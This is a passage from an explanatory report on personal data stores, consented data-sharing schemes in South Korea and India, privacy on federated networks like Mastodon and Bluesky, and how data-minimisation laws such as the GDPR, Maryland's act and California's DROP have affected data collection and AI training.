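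A financial industry official quoted by Financial News complained that "consent in name only" harms consumers while letting companies avoid responsibility. Solove similarly warns that a documented "yes" can protect the company that obtained it.

South Korea is extending the approach beyond finance. Digital Today describes a general right for people to have their personal data sent wherever they want, and the country's data protection authority, the PIPC (2026), has begun preparing to include employment and education records. In principle, people could use this right to fill their own data stores, though the companies would still have their copies.

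### India's Account Aggregator

India's scheme, which began in September 2021, separates permission from storage. An account aggregator is a licensed company that carries financial records from one firm to another. Suppose Bridget applies for a loan, and the lender asks for six months of bank statements through an aggregator's app. The app shows her what the lender wants and why. If she agrees, her bank sends the statements in encrypted form through the aggregator, which can't read or keep them. Both the bank and the lender then have copies.

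The data became available long before people used it. Panda's *All 12 public sector banks go live on account aggregator network* reports that all the state-owned banks had joined the network by August 2022, after a "nudge" from the finance minister. Customers could by then share data from more than a billion accounts, but had linked fewer than one in a thousand of them.

| Date | Accounts linked |
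|---|---|
| August 2022 | 0.97 million |
| December 2023 | 39 million |
| December 2024 | 120 million |
| September 2025 | 223 million |
| March 2026 | 285 million |
| September 2026 | More than 310 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India*, and the last comes from Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). The two figures in between come from the government, which took them from Sahamati, so they aren't an independent check. Sahamati is the industry's association and has been its official self-regulator since June 2026.

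Account totals are also easy to mistake for numbers of people, but one person can link several accounts. The Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework* described the 223 million as users, while the department described the 285 million six months later as accounts. Lokmat Times' *India's Account Aggregators cross 100 mn consents* (2024) gives a better guide to the number of people, with an estimate of 80 to 90 million, or nearly 8% of adults, in August 2024. SMEStreet's *Sahamati Highlights AA Use in Lending, Insurance, and Capital Markets* (2025) reports that 47.7 million people obtained a financial service through account aggregators in the financial year ending March 2025.

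Most of the growth came from lending. In the year to March 2026, lenders used the system for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, or 8.4% by value of all lending to individuals and small businesses. Nearly a fifth of the loans went to people who had never had formal credit. Bank records can help such people by giving lenders some evidence that they are likely to repay.

The supporters' second premise depends on how often people agree to share their data, and India also provides rare evidence about this. Sahamati (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies had made 1,972 million requests through the system and customers had fulfilled 493 million, or one in four. Even at that rate, asking is little trouble for a lender. People probably gave up halfway on some of the other requests or met a technical fault, rather than refusing.

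Each consent can also release a lot of data. Companies had fetched data more than 6 billion times under 500 million consents, an average of about 12 times per consent. A lender might fetch data repeatedly to monitor a borrower's account throughout the loan.

### Schemes that companies could ignore

Japan encouraged data sharing without making companies take part. In 2018 the government published guidelines for "information banks", which manage a person's data and pass it to other companies under terms the person has accepted. An industry federation certified the first ones in 2019. Certification was voluntary and didn't give an information bank the power to demand data from a shop or an employer. Only a handful of companies obtained certification, and the scheme stayed much smaller than South Korea's or India's.

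The European Union tried to build trust in intermediaries by regulating them. Under its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, a company that passes data between people and businesses has to notify a national authority and run the service as a separate legal entity. It can't use the data for its own purposes. Two years later, the public register listed a few dozen companies at most. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary and no longer requiring a separate legal entity. These changes would reduce intermediaries' costs but wouldn't supply them with data.

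| Scheme | Must companies release data to it? | Reported scale | Who has the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athumi's pods, Flanders | No | Services for single documents; no general vault by October 2026 | The pod, the original holder and the recipient |
| MyData, South Korea | Yes, if they are financial firms | 190 million sign-ups, with duplicates | The original firm and the operator |
| Account Aggregator, India | Partly | More than 310 million linked accounts | The original firm and the recipient |
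| Information banks, Japan | No | A handful of certified companies | The original firm, usually the information bank, and the recipient |
| Registered intermediaries, EU | No | A few dozen companies at most | Depends on the service |

India's entry is "partly" because its central bank never required every firm to join. But since 2023, regulated firms that want to receive data through the system have also had to share their own.

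### Why most stores stay empty

Researchers have offered several explanations for the failure of personal data stores. Comparing those stores with the state-backed schemes helps to test these explanations, but the comparison is rough because financial records are unusually easy to standardize and a cheaper loan is an unusually clear reward.

The effort of setting up a store clearly matters, but it can't be the main obstacle to using one. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most such systems require people to install software, and that few users know how to configure it safely. South Korea's operators and the Flemish government both built their services into apps that people already had. But Indians have to find their accounts, link them and approve each request, and they have done so hundreds of millions of times. CGAP, which surveyed 1,860 smartphone users there in late 2024, even attributes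 the scheme's growth to convenience, because people would otherwise usually have to collect and submit the documents themselves.

A lack of revenue is a more serious problem. AllAdvantage attracted millions of members by paying them, but couldn't earn enough from advertisers to continue. In 2023 Athumi had sales of €289,387 and spent €8.6 million on goods and services, but this was its first year, and most of its platforms did not yet charge fees on its behalf. Even in South Korea, the banks' MyData services had low profits and a small share of the market, which Development Asia's *Transforming the Republic of Korea's Banking Industry Through MyData 2.0* attributes to their passive approach to selling.

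MyData operators earn money by analysing customers' finances and recommending cards, loans and investments. But a personal data store that did the same would be profiling its owners for profit. One that didn't would have to charge either its owners, who can leave their data with companies for free, or the companies, which would rather not pay for data they already have.

Personal data stores also need users and services to adopt them at around the same time. Suppose it would cost Bridget's supermarket £200,000 a year to read purchases from customers' data stores, and each customer with a store would bring in an extra £2 of profit a year. The supermarket would need 100,000 such customers before it was worth connecting. Suppose also that people will set up a store only if five of the services they use will accept it. If nobody has a store, no service connects, so nobody sets one up. Everybody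 using stores might be just as stable as nobody using them, but there is no easy way to get from one to the other.

Narayanan and colleagues add that the arrangement could collapse even after both sides had joined. The supermarket could offer £5 to any customer who shared data with it directly. Once enough accepted that fewer than 100,000 still used stores, the supermarket would disconnect. The remaining customers would then have one fewer service and less reason to stay. Narayanan and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully explain the failures, because intermediaries such as employment agents have survived in other markets that face the same problem.

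A legal duty to release data solves half of the problem by filling the store with data. In South Korea, even the first person to sign up could see records from the whole financial system. Without such a duty, a store starts empty, and the GDPR's right to data portability is too weak to fill it. A company can usually take a month to respond, and has to send the data directly to another service only where that is technically feasible. A copy of Bridget's purchases that arrives a month late would be little use to an app that plans this week's meals.

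Newer EU laws go further. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users, and any services they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the users' data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets owners of connected devices have the readings sent to a company of their choice. Bridget could use it to have her glucose readings sent to a store as her monitor produced them. If people stayed away from personal data stores only because the stores were empty, these laws should lead many more people to use one.

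Early figures from India's data-sharing scheme suggest that giving people the ability to share their data isn't enough to get them to do it. In August 2022 people could already share data from a billion accounts, and almost nobody did. Use grew when many lenders began asking for the data. CGAP reports that half the lending in the scheme's first three years took place in the last six months. By March 2026, 989 institutions were receiving data through the scheme and only 179 were supplying it.

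The best explanation for these schemes is therefore that most services gain nothing by asking a data store for data. An Indian lender gains a great deal, because the records it wants are in another company's database. A supermarket already has records of what Bridget buys, so it would have no reason to ask her data store unless it lost them or the store contained something extra, such as her glucose readings.

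This counts against the supporters' first premise, that data will move into people's stores and companies will stop keeping full copies. In South Korea and India, people use consented sharing because it gives companies data they didn't have, and neither scheme requires the original holder to delete anything. A store meant to leave companies with less data would have to spread without the companies' help, or a law would have to limit what they could keep.

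## What federated platforms keep private

A federated platform is a social network made of separately run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol. A few million people use the best known, Mastodon and Bluesky. These platforms have spread without pressure from a law or a bank. They are the largest real-world test of decentralised personal data, and they show that taking data away from one big company can make it easier for everyone else to collect.

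### A few million users, mostly on the largest servers

| Network | Accounts | Active accounts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | 8.56 million | 672,000 in a month | About October 2026 |
| All servers using Mastodon's protocol, ActivityPub | 13.9 million | 1.3 million in a month | About October 2026 |
| Bluesky | 48.0 million | 2.70 million in a week | Late November and early December 2026 |

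The first two rows come from FediDB's live count, *Fediverse Software*. Hubert (2026) noted the same monthly total on 26 October. The Bluesky figures come from bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* and *Bluesky this week* (2026).

All these totals are rough. Anders_S (2026) points out in *FediDB expanderar* that FediDB's measurements differ from its closest rival's, sometimes by a wide margin. About 71,000 of the active accounts in FediDB's total run on software made for bots. The Bluesky count relies on public actions such as posts and likes, so it misses people who only read.

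Neither Mastodon nor Bluesky is close to replacing the commercial networks. Mastodon gained more than two million active users in the month after Elon Musk bought Twitter, lost many of them by the following summer and has slowly declined since, according to the blogger Matt Birchler, quoted in *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026). Bluesky had 1.43 million active accounts on one day in early December. Threads, Meta's competitor, had an estimated 141 million daily users in January, according to notes on James Ball's article *Is Bluesky dying?*.

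Most people also use a server that somebody else runs. FediDB lists 8,397 sites that use the publishing program Ghost, with one account each, and about 15,800 WordPress sites, which average fewer than two accounts each. Together these make up 59% of the network's servers but hold 0.3% of its accounts. *Federating Governance* (2026) found that Mastodon has a few very large servers and many small ones. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) observes that newcomers from commercial networks tend to join the largest, mastodon.social, which is also the first option on Mastodon's website. Nobody has a firm figure for that server's share of all users. In *Fediverse Sharing* (2025), 63% of 20,456 Mastodon users were on it, but the study covered only people who had been in contact with Threads users.

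Bluesky is more concentrated. Bluesky (2026) reports that third parties run most of the network's thousands of servers, but those servers hold very few of the accounts. The five independent hosts with the most active accounts had about 241,000 accounts in late November, or 0.5% of the total, and 98,000 of those were on a service that copies accounts from networks such as Mastodon. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* counted about 3,200 active hosts in September. Even if a different person ran each one, there would be only about one host operator for every 15,000 Bluesky accounts.

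### Two ways to hold an account

If Bridget joins Mastodon, she chooses a "home server" to store her account and posts. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) explains that the home server also shares her posts with other servers, so that people on those servers can follow her. If she later deletes a post, her server can ask the others to delete their copies, but it can't force them to.

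Bridget would have to trust whoever ran her server, who could read her private messages unless she encrypted them. Most operators are volunteers. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes how operators rushed one October to protect their machines from a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, and one German server temporarily shut down. Another server had to deal with spam from many hijacked accounts. A drawback of spreading data out is that thousands of amateurs have to fix the same flaw.

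*The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) describes Bluesky's three parts. A personal data server stores a user's posts, likes and follows. A relay gathers the contents of all these servers into one stream, and apps read the stream to build the feeds people see. Users who come to distrust the company that hosts them can move to another host and keep their identity, posts and followers.

Unlike a Solid pod, a Bluesky personal data server publishes almost everything it holds, so Bridget could decide where her data was kept but not who could read it.

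### What anyone can collect

The public stream includes likes, follows and blocks as well as posts. *Bluesky this week* (2026), by the small independent website bskycheck, draws on every post, like and follow on the network. Skylens' *Who blocked you on Bluesky?* uses an index of blocks that its maker built in October 2026 by reading all 3.6 million existing accounts that had ever blocked someone. If Bridget blocked her manager, he could look it up and suspect she was hiding something.

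On one day in early December, Bluesky's 1.43 million active accounts produced about 30 million public posts, likes, reposts, follows and blocks, an average of 21 each. More than two-thirds were likes. Only 606,041 of the accounts posted anything, so more than half left a public record without writing anything. Kosinski and colleagues had to ask volunteers for the Facebook likes they used to predict private traits, whereas they could read every Bluesky user's likes without asking.

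Collecting all this is cheap. *Bluesky Report* put the cost of running a relay at about $34 a month in 2025, although *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes the work as demanding compared with hosting a few accounts. Storing years of posts would cost more. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers downloaded the whole identity directory, which held 66.9 million records. That is more than the number of users because bots, spam accounts and infrastructure also have identities. In March 2026, Bluesky even gave a grant for a complete mirror of the network's public data, which *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) presents as a way to help the network survive if a company fails.

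In November 2024, many Bluesky users discovered how open the network was when a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published one million Bluesky posts. He withdrew the collection after an outcry, but within about a week other people had published larger ones, including one with almost 300 million posts. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that a significant number of Bluesky's users had left X because it trained AI on their posts, and that many were aghast to find outsiders could do the same on Bluesky.

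Mastodon is harder to copy in full because its posts are spread across many servers and no single stream carries them all. *MurkySky* (2025) notes that some servers also discourage collection on ethical and privacy grounds. But a collector can still read public posts on the web, or run a server and receive copies.

### Asking collectors to stop

Bluesky replied to the outcry by comparing itself to the open web, where a site can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but visitors can ignore it. *Is Bluesky really protecting your data or just playing the PR game* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Bluesky's chief executive, Jay Graber, announced a similar system for users in March 2025. Users could attach a public note to their accounts allowing or refusing four kinds of reuse: generative AI, copying to other networks, bulk datasets and public archives.

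*Fediverse Report* explains that the default is "undefined" rather than yes or no, and that collectors would decide for themselves how to treat people who hadn't chosen. Many people never change a default setting, so much of the decision would be left to collectors. *ATmosphere Report* (2025) adds that the notes would have no legal force.

The technology writer Molly White supported the proposal because scraping was already happening and users had no way to object to it. She thought its weakness was its reliance on the goodwill of scrapers, some of whom had ignored robots.txt or used pirated material, but that it could give later enforcement something to build on. Nobody appears to have measured how many collectors check for such notes. Compliance will probably vary, since in 2024 one person withdrew his collection when users complained and others responded by publishing bigger ones.

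Profiling might continue even if every company obeyed users' stated preferences. An employer could show Bridget's posts to an existing AI model and ask whether she seems ill, without training a model on them. In April 2026, the developer ngerakines proposed more detailed choices that separate training from this kind of use. Someone could refuse training but let a model consult their posts when answering a question, or make an exception for one company. Bluesky's version has a single AI setting, named for synthetic content generation, and it may not cover a private guess about someone's health.

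In June 2025, Mastodon announced contract terms for the mastodon.social server that forbade scraping it for AI training. Such terms apply to one server, and a collector who receives copies of the same posts through another server may never have agreed to them.

### The log that outsiders don't get

A commercial network also records which posts people open, how long they pause over a video and which advertisements they click. Mastodon promises a chronological feed with no advertisements, so it has little use for such a record. A server's operator could still log which pages users request, but no company has the logs of all 8,699 servers.

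| | Large commercial network | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | The company, and outsiders within its limits | Anyone, server by server | Anyone, in one stream |
| Likes | The company, and often other users | The servers involved, and often other users | Anyone, in one stream |
| Blocks | The company | The servers involved | Anyone |
| What someone reads, and for how long | The company | Potentially their own server | Potentially the company behind their app |
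| Private messages | The company, unless encrypted | The operators of both servers, unless encrypted | Bluesky, for its built-in messages |

Bluesky protects the record of what people read less well than Mastodon does, because most Bluesky users rely on one company's app and servers. That company could keep a central log of their reading. Unlike Facebook users, those who objected could leave without losing their followers.

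Laws can also create new central records. By the end of 2025, 364,960 Bluesky accounts had passed an age check through a service owned by Epic Games, which keeps a list of more than 30 million people it has checked for various apps.

Whether Bridget is better off depends on who wants to profile her. On Facebook, an insurer can pay Meta to find likely customers, but it doesn't receive her record. On Bluesky, the insurer could download her likes, posts and follows and give them to an AI model. The company that runs the network therefore loses some of its advantage, while employers, insurers, scammers and AI developers gain access to her data.

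The protection also depends on the type of fact. Language models can infer someone's town, age or occupation from ordinary posts, so an open network probably exposes such lasting facts more than a closed one does. The missing log matters more for temporary states and for predicting purchases. If Bridget reread a post about complications four times on a bad evening, Facebook could record it, but no outsider could see it on Mastodon or Bluesky. Public likes are timestamped, though, so a run of them at three in the morning would still suggest that she couldn't sleep.

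Open data can also help a manipulator find out what works. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains how outside researchers can run experiments on Bluesky and watch the results in the complete stream, including the behaviour of people outside the experiment. On a closed network, they would usually need the company's help. A political campaign could use the same method to test messages on particular kinds of people. The campaign would see who liked or reposted each message, but not who changed their mind without reacting publicly.

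### Making posts less public

The simplest remedy is to let people post to a limited audience. Mastodon already lets users restrict a post to their followers and approve each follower first. This keeps the post away from scrapers, but every follower's server receives a copy. If a user's 200 followers were spread over 60 servers, the operators of all 60 could read her post about her diabetes.

Posting only to followers also limits how many people see her posts. Suppose she wants sponsors for her charity walk. A followers-only appeal can reach her 200 followers, but if the appeal is public and ten of them each repost it to 150 other people, it can reach 1,700. She would probably accept the smaller audience for her glucose readings but not for the appeal, even though the appeal also hints at her condition.

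Bluesky was further behind. In March 2025 it planned to finish a new system of app permissions, then work on shared private data, and then on encrypted messages within the protocol. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipients can undo, would remove the need to trust server operators. But it works only for a known list of recipients, so it can't be used for posts that strangers are supposed to find. It also makes moderation harder, because Bluesky scans all images and video for adult content and couldn't scan files it was unable to open. Recipients could still report abusive messages, as they did 134,951 times in 2025.

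The third remedy is to restrict who can read public posts. Bluesky has a setting that hides an account from people who aren't logged in, but only in its own app. *Bluesky Firehose Explained* (wiert.me, 2026) reproduces the company's warning that other apps may ignore the setting and that it "does not make your account private". A stricter version would close the stream of public posts to anyone who doesn't have permission to read it.

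Closing the stream would stop casual scraping, but it would also make the network less decentralised. In one week in November, 146 other apps wrote to the network through the same system. Blacksky, a community that began on Bluesky, runs its own relay, data server and app. Its relay tracks more than 36 million accounts, according to plurality. Without access to the stream, Blacksky's members would depend on Bluesky again. Somebody would also have to decide which relays to approve.

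In 2023, when Twitter (now X) began to require logins and limit how many posts people could read, Mastodon had a second surge of users. Even with these restrictions, X supplied posts to its sister company xAI to help train the chatbot Grok.

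## What data-minimisation laws have changed

Personal data stores reduce the data companies hold only if the companies stop keeping their own copies, which few have volunteered to do. Data-minimisation laws would force them to, by allowing an organisation to collect and keep only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. The EU's version is part of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects.

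### Necessary for what?

Under the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, wording the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Schrems v Meta* (2024). A companion rule, purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes.

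How much data a company can collect under minimisation rules depends on how broad its purpose is. If Bridget's supermarket collects data to deliver her groceries, it needs her address and her order but not her date of birth. If its purpose is to "personalise your experience", it could argue that it needs almost everything. Two rulings against Meta have made that argument harder to make.

The 2023 case began when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Meta combining people's Facebook data with records from its other services and outside websites. Meta argued that it needed the combined data to fulfil its contract with users. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the court held that a contract justifies such processing only if the company can't provide its main service without it. A company can instead rely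 on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, but only for what is strictly necessary and only if users' rights don't outweigh those interests.

The court was stricter about sensitive data. Suppose that Bridget lives in the EU and reads a diabetes charity's website, which sends Meta a record of her visit. If the visit reveals something about anyone's health, Meta may not link it to her account without a special justification, such as her explicit consent. The rule would also apply if her sister's visit revealed Bridget's illness. Visiting a page does not make the visit public, and pressing a "Like" button there counts as publishing only if the person had knowingly chosen to show such things to everyone.

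Meta could still ask for consent. People who refuse must get a version of the network without the processing, "if necessary, for an appropriate fee", according to *EU Top Court*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans a choice between a monthly subscription and personalised advertisements. The European Commission fined it €200 million for this in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, and Meta agreed to offer a free version with advertisements that are less personalised from January 2026.

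The privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged how much data Meta used for advertising. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". The court also held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise his advertisements.

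If Bridget clicked "agree" without reading, her data store would release whatever the company had requested, but under the ruling, minimisation would still limit what the company could do with it. The court didn't say how many months of data are too many, so regulators and national courts have to decide case by case.

### Fewer cookies, better predictions

The GDPR has kept tracking slightly below the level it would otherwise have reached. Among 718 websites that five million Europeans and Americans visited between April 2018 and December 2019, those that complied with the law used an average of 12 tracking companies each, compared with an estimated 13 without the law. Tracking still grew over the period.

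Collecting less data doesn't necessarily make people harder to predict. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) measures both data collection and prediction accuracy, using records from a company that works with many of the world's largest online travel agencies. When someone searches for a flight on one of these agencies' websites, the company estimates how likely they are to buy from that site. If a purchase looks unlikely, it shows them ads from rival agencies. The company recognises returning visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser, and can't observe people who refuse it.

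Aridor and colleagues compared websites in major European countries with websites in places where the GDPR didn't apply, from mid-April to late July 2018. The company that supplied their data saw about 12.5% fewer cookies because of the law. But the share of cookies it saw repeatedly rose by 8%, so the remaining visitors were easier to follow.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people each visit a website four times. Ninety keep their cookies, so the company sees 90 visitors who return. The other ten delete their cookies after every visit, so they look like 40 people who each came once. The company sees 130 apparent visitors, of whom 69% return. If the ten people refuse cookies instead, their 40 false identities disappear, and all 90 remaining visitors return. The company has lost 31% of its cookies but only 10% of its people, and its remaining data is cleaner. Aridor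 and colleagues think something like this explains much of their result, though people who trusted a website enough to visit often may also have been more willing to accept its cookies.

The researchers found no sign that the company's predictions got worse. One measure is how often the algorithm gives a higher score to a search that led to a purchase than to one that didn't. This rose by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of roughly 0.9 points to a rise of 3.4. The average error also rose, but mainly because a larger share of searches now ended in a purchase. The algorithm predicted that most people would leave without buying, so its biggest errors were on buyers.

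Advertising revenue fell at first because there were fewer people to advertise to. Advertisers then bid more for those who remained, and the overall loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

The law therefore protected the people who refused, since this company could no longer follow them or show them its advertisements. It did not protect the people who agreed, and may have made them slightly more predictable. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people who share their data expose those who don't. Here the opposite happened, as cautious people exposed the rest when they stopped adding noise to the data.

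This matters for the supporters' third premise, that companies would have fewer and thinner profiles. The GDPR left this company with fewer profiles, but the ones it kept were more complete. Data stores could have the same effect if only cautious people used them. However, the result comes from one company in one industry, in the first two months of a law that many websites were not yet obeying. The company also based each prediction on what a person had done on the website they were using, so a business that depends on tracking people across many websites might lose more.

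### Apple's prompt

Apple introduced a private rule with a similar aim in April 2021. An iPhone app must now ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. Estimates of the share of people who agree range from about a quarter to about half.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. Tracking individuals had become harder, but the apps contained about as much tracking software as before. Some apps got around the rule by fingerprinting, which identifies a phone from a combination of details such as its model and settings.

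The prompt seems to have reduced influence more than the GDPR did. In a later study of online shops, Aridor and other colleagues found that click rates fell by more than a third for Meta advertisements that relied on data from outside Meta. This fits the Meta advertising experiment, in which losing such data made it more expensive to win customers.

The prompt may also have reduced fraud. Bo Bian and colleagues compared American postcodes with different shares of iPhone users. Where the share was 10% higher, complaints about financial fraud fell by about 3% after the change. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since iPhone owners differ from other people in income and age, but it is some of the only evidence linking a limit on data collection to a fall in harmful influence.

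| Rule | Change in collection | Change in prediction or influence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, on 718 websites | About 12 tracking companies per site instead of 13 | Not measured |
| GDPR, on travel websites | 12.5% fewer cookies | No detectable loss of predictive power |
| Apple's prompt | No identifier from people who refuse, but as much tracking software | Over a third fewer clicks on some advertisements; possibly less fraud |

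One reason for the difference may be that Apple controls the phone. A website designs its own cookie banner and can make "accept" the easiest choice, whereas Apple writes most of the tracking prompt and the phone enforces the user's refusal.

Neither the GDPR nor Apple's tracking prompt weakens companies that observe people on their own services. Two studies cited by Aridor and colleagues found that the market for web tracking became more concentrated after the GDPR, to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Apple also has its own advertising interests, and France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 for how it introduced the prompt.

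### Maryland's stricter test

Under the GDPR, a company states its purpose and then collects the data necessary for it. Under Maryland's privacy law, by contrast, a business may collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the person requested, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*. For sensitive data, such as health records or precise location, collection must be strictly necessary, and the business may not sell the data at all.

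Maryland's ban on data sales applies even when a person consents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025), which says no earlier comprehensive state privacy law was this strict. If Bridget lived there, her supermarket couldn't sell an insurer data that revealed her diabetes, even if she had ticked a box allowing it. A personal data store would release the data as soon as she agreed.

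The law is less clear about advertising. TrueVault, which sells compliance software, says in *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* only that a shop "perhaps" needs targeted advertising to "maintain" its website. The law gives people a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which suggests that legislators expected some to continue.

It also has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to governments, many financial firms, public information, or people in their role as employees, so it wouldn't stop the bus company from collecting data about Bridget as a payroll clerk. Most businesses that handle data on fewer than 35,000 residents are exempt too.

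It is too early to measure what Maryland's privacy law has achieved. It took effect in October 2025 but doesn't apply to processing before April 2026 (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law*). Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving businesses 60 days to correct a violation before penalising them. Fines can then reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeat offences.

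California's general rule is closer to Europe's. A business may use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. In March 2025 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding more personal information than it needed from people trying to opt out of data sales.

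### Deleting data from brokers

California has gone further than Europe with data brokers. State law defines a data broker, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Update*, as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Californians used to have to contact each broker separately. Few did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, which used the brokers' own figures for 2024.

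Since January 2026, California residents have been able to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request. A resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number into a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The website turns each detail into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. Brokers download these hashes, hash their own records in the same way, and must delete a person's data when two hashes match. Since 1 August, brokers have had to check for requests at least every 45 days.

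CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) says a deletion request takes under ten minutes to make. Contacting 650 brokers separately, at five minutes each, would take 54 hours. But if a broker identifies someone only by an old phone number, and that person leaves the number out of the request, the broker finds no match and the record stays.

According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October, and it reached over 650 registered brokers. At least one broker had deleted data on 99% of users, and at least 100 had deleted data on 70%. If those percentages cover everyone who signed up, brokers had made at least 38 million deletions in about two months. No personal data store is known to have removed a comparable amount of data from companies' databases.

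Even so, only about 1.4% of Californians had signed up, after a publicity campaign budgeted at $7.9 million, or roughly $14 per sign-up. The companies can still train their models on data about the other 98.6%. When 100 brokers delete a person's records, other brokers may still hold some, although many will have had nothing on that person.

A broker that ignored matching requests from 5,000 people for 45 days could owe $45 million in penalties, at $200 per request per day, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026). But a broker that never registers may never check the list. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced a decision in August against Cybba, a company that had failed to register by the 2025 deadline.

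Nobody appears to have measured whether people who use DROP receive fewer scams, see less targeted advertising or pay different prices. DROP cuts off much of one source of profile data, the data that others sell, but leaves the other four mostly unaffected. Brokers may keep information that someone gave them directly or that comes from public records.

### Public posts as training data

Minimisation rules are weakest for public information, the kind AI developers collect most. Maryland's definition of personal data excludes it, and so do California's deletion rules. The GDPR covers public posts, but European courts have so far let Meta train AI models on them.

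Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, unless they objected. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta. The court refused four days before the training began. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and no less intrusive way to do so as effectively. It also gave weight to users' right to object, and to Meta's assurance that the training data would not include identifiers such as names and email addresses.

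This was an urgent application, so the decision didn't settle the question for good. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application because it was no longer urgent.

The court's formal answer in the Schrems case prevents Meta from treating a public remark as permission to use other data about the same subject, but it doesn't cover what Meta may do with the remark itself. In *CJEU* (2024), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, interprets the ruling more broadly, as limiting public data to the purposes for which people originally published it. On that reading, Meta couldn't train a model on Bridget's post about the charity walk, because she wrote it to find sponsors.

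Bridget could object to Meta's use of her posts, but her objection wouldn't cover a friend's public post congratulating her on managing her diabetes. If she objected after training, the model would already have learned from her posts.

### Guesses and conversations

The GDPR treats inferences about an identifiable person as personal data, and California's law does the same for inferences that a business uses to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see these inferences. As written, both laws cover more than the European right to data portability, which excludes inferences.

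Limiting what companies collect is still a poor way to stop them from inferring things they haven't collected. Bridget's supermarket needs to know what she buys so it can charge her and handle returns. Even if it obeys every limit on collection, those records could be enough to estimate that she has diabetes. Purpose limitation should stop the supermarket from using her receipts this way without permission, but an outsider would struggle to find out if it did. If a broker deletes its estimate about her, a model trained on other people's data can produce the same one as soon as it receives a few of her purchases.

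The information people give an AI assistant is even harder to limit. California's deletion system doesn't cover it, because a company that talks to its own customers isn't acting as a data broker. Maryland's test depends on what the requested service needs, and a company offering an assistant that is meant to know its user well can claim to need a lot of data. The test is easier to apply to a narrower service, such as a recipe app, which may need to know that a user avoids sugar but not that she has argued with her sister.

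Purpose limitation offers more protection here than data minimisation, because it restricts what a company can do with a conversation after collecting it. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. When the change took effect that December, it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, which all have strict data protection laws. People there gained some protection from having their conversations used to influence them, even though Meta didn't have to collect less.

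### The proposal to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes that would have made the GDPR much weaker against AI systems. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, information would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new article would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data.

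The change to the definition could have exempted many AI developers from the GDPR. If a broker replaced Bridget's name with a number and sold her purchase records to a developer who couldn't trace the number back to her, the developer would have no duties to her under the GDPR, including minimisation. What counts as "reasonable means" of identifying someone is also changing quickly, because AI agents can now sometimes identify the person behind an anonymous account for a few dollars. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal would narrow the definition further than court rulings had and could encourage companies to look for loopholes.

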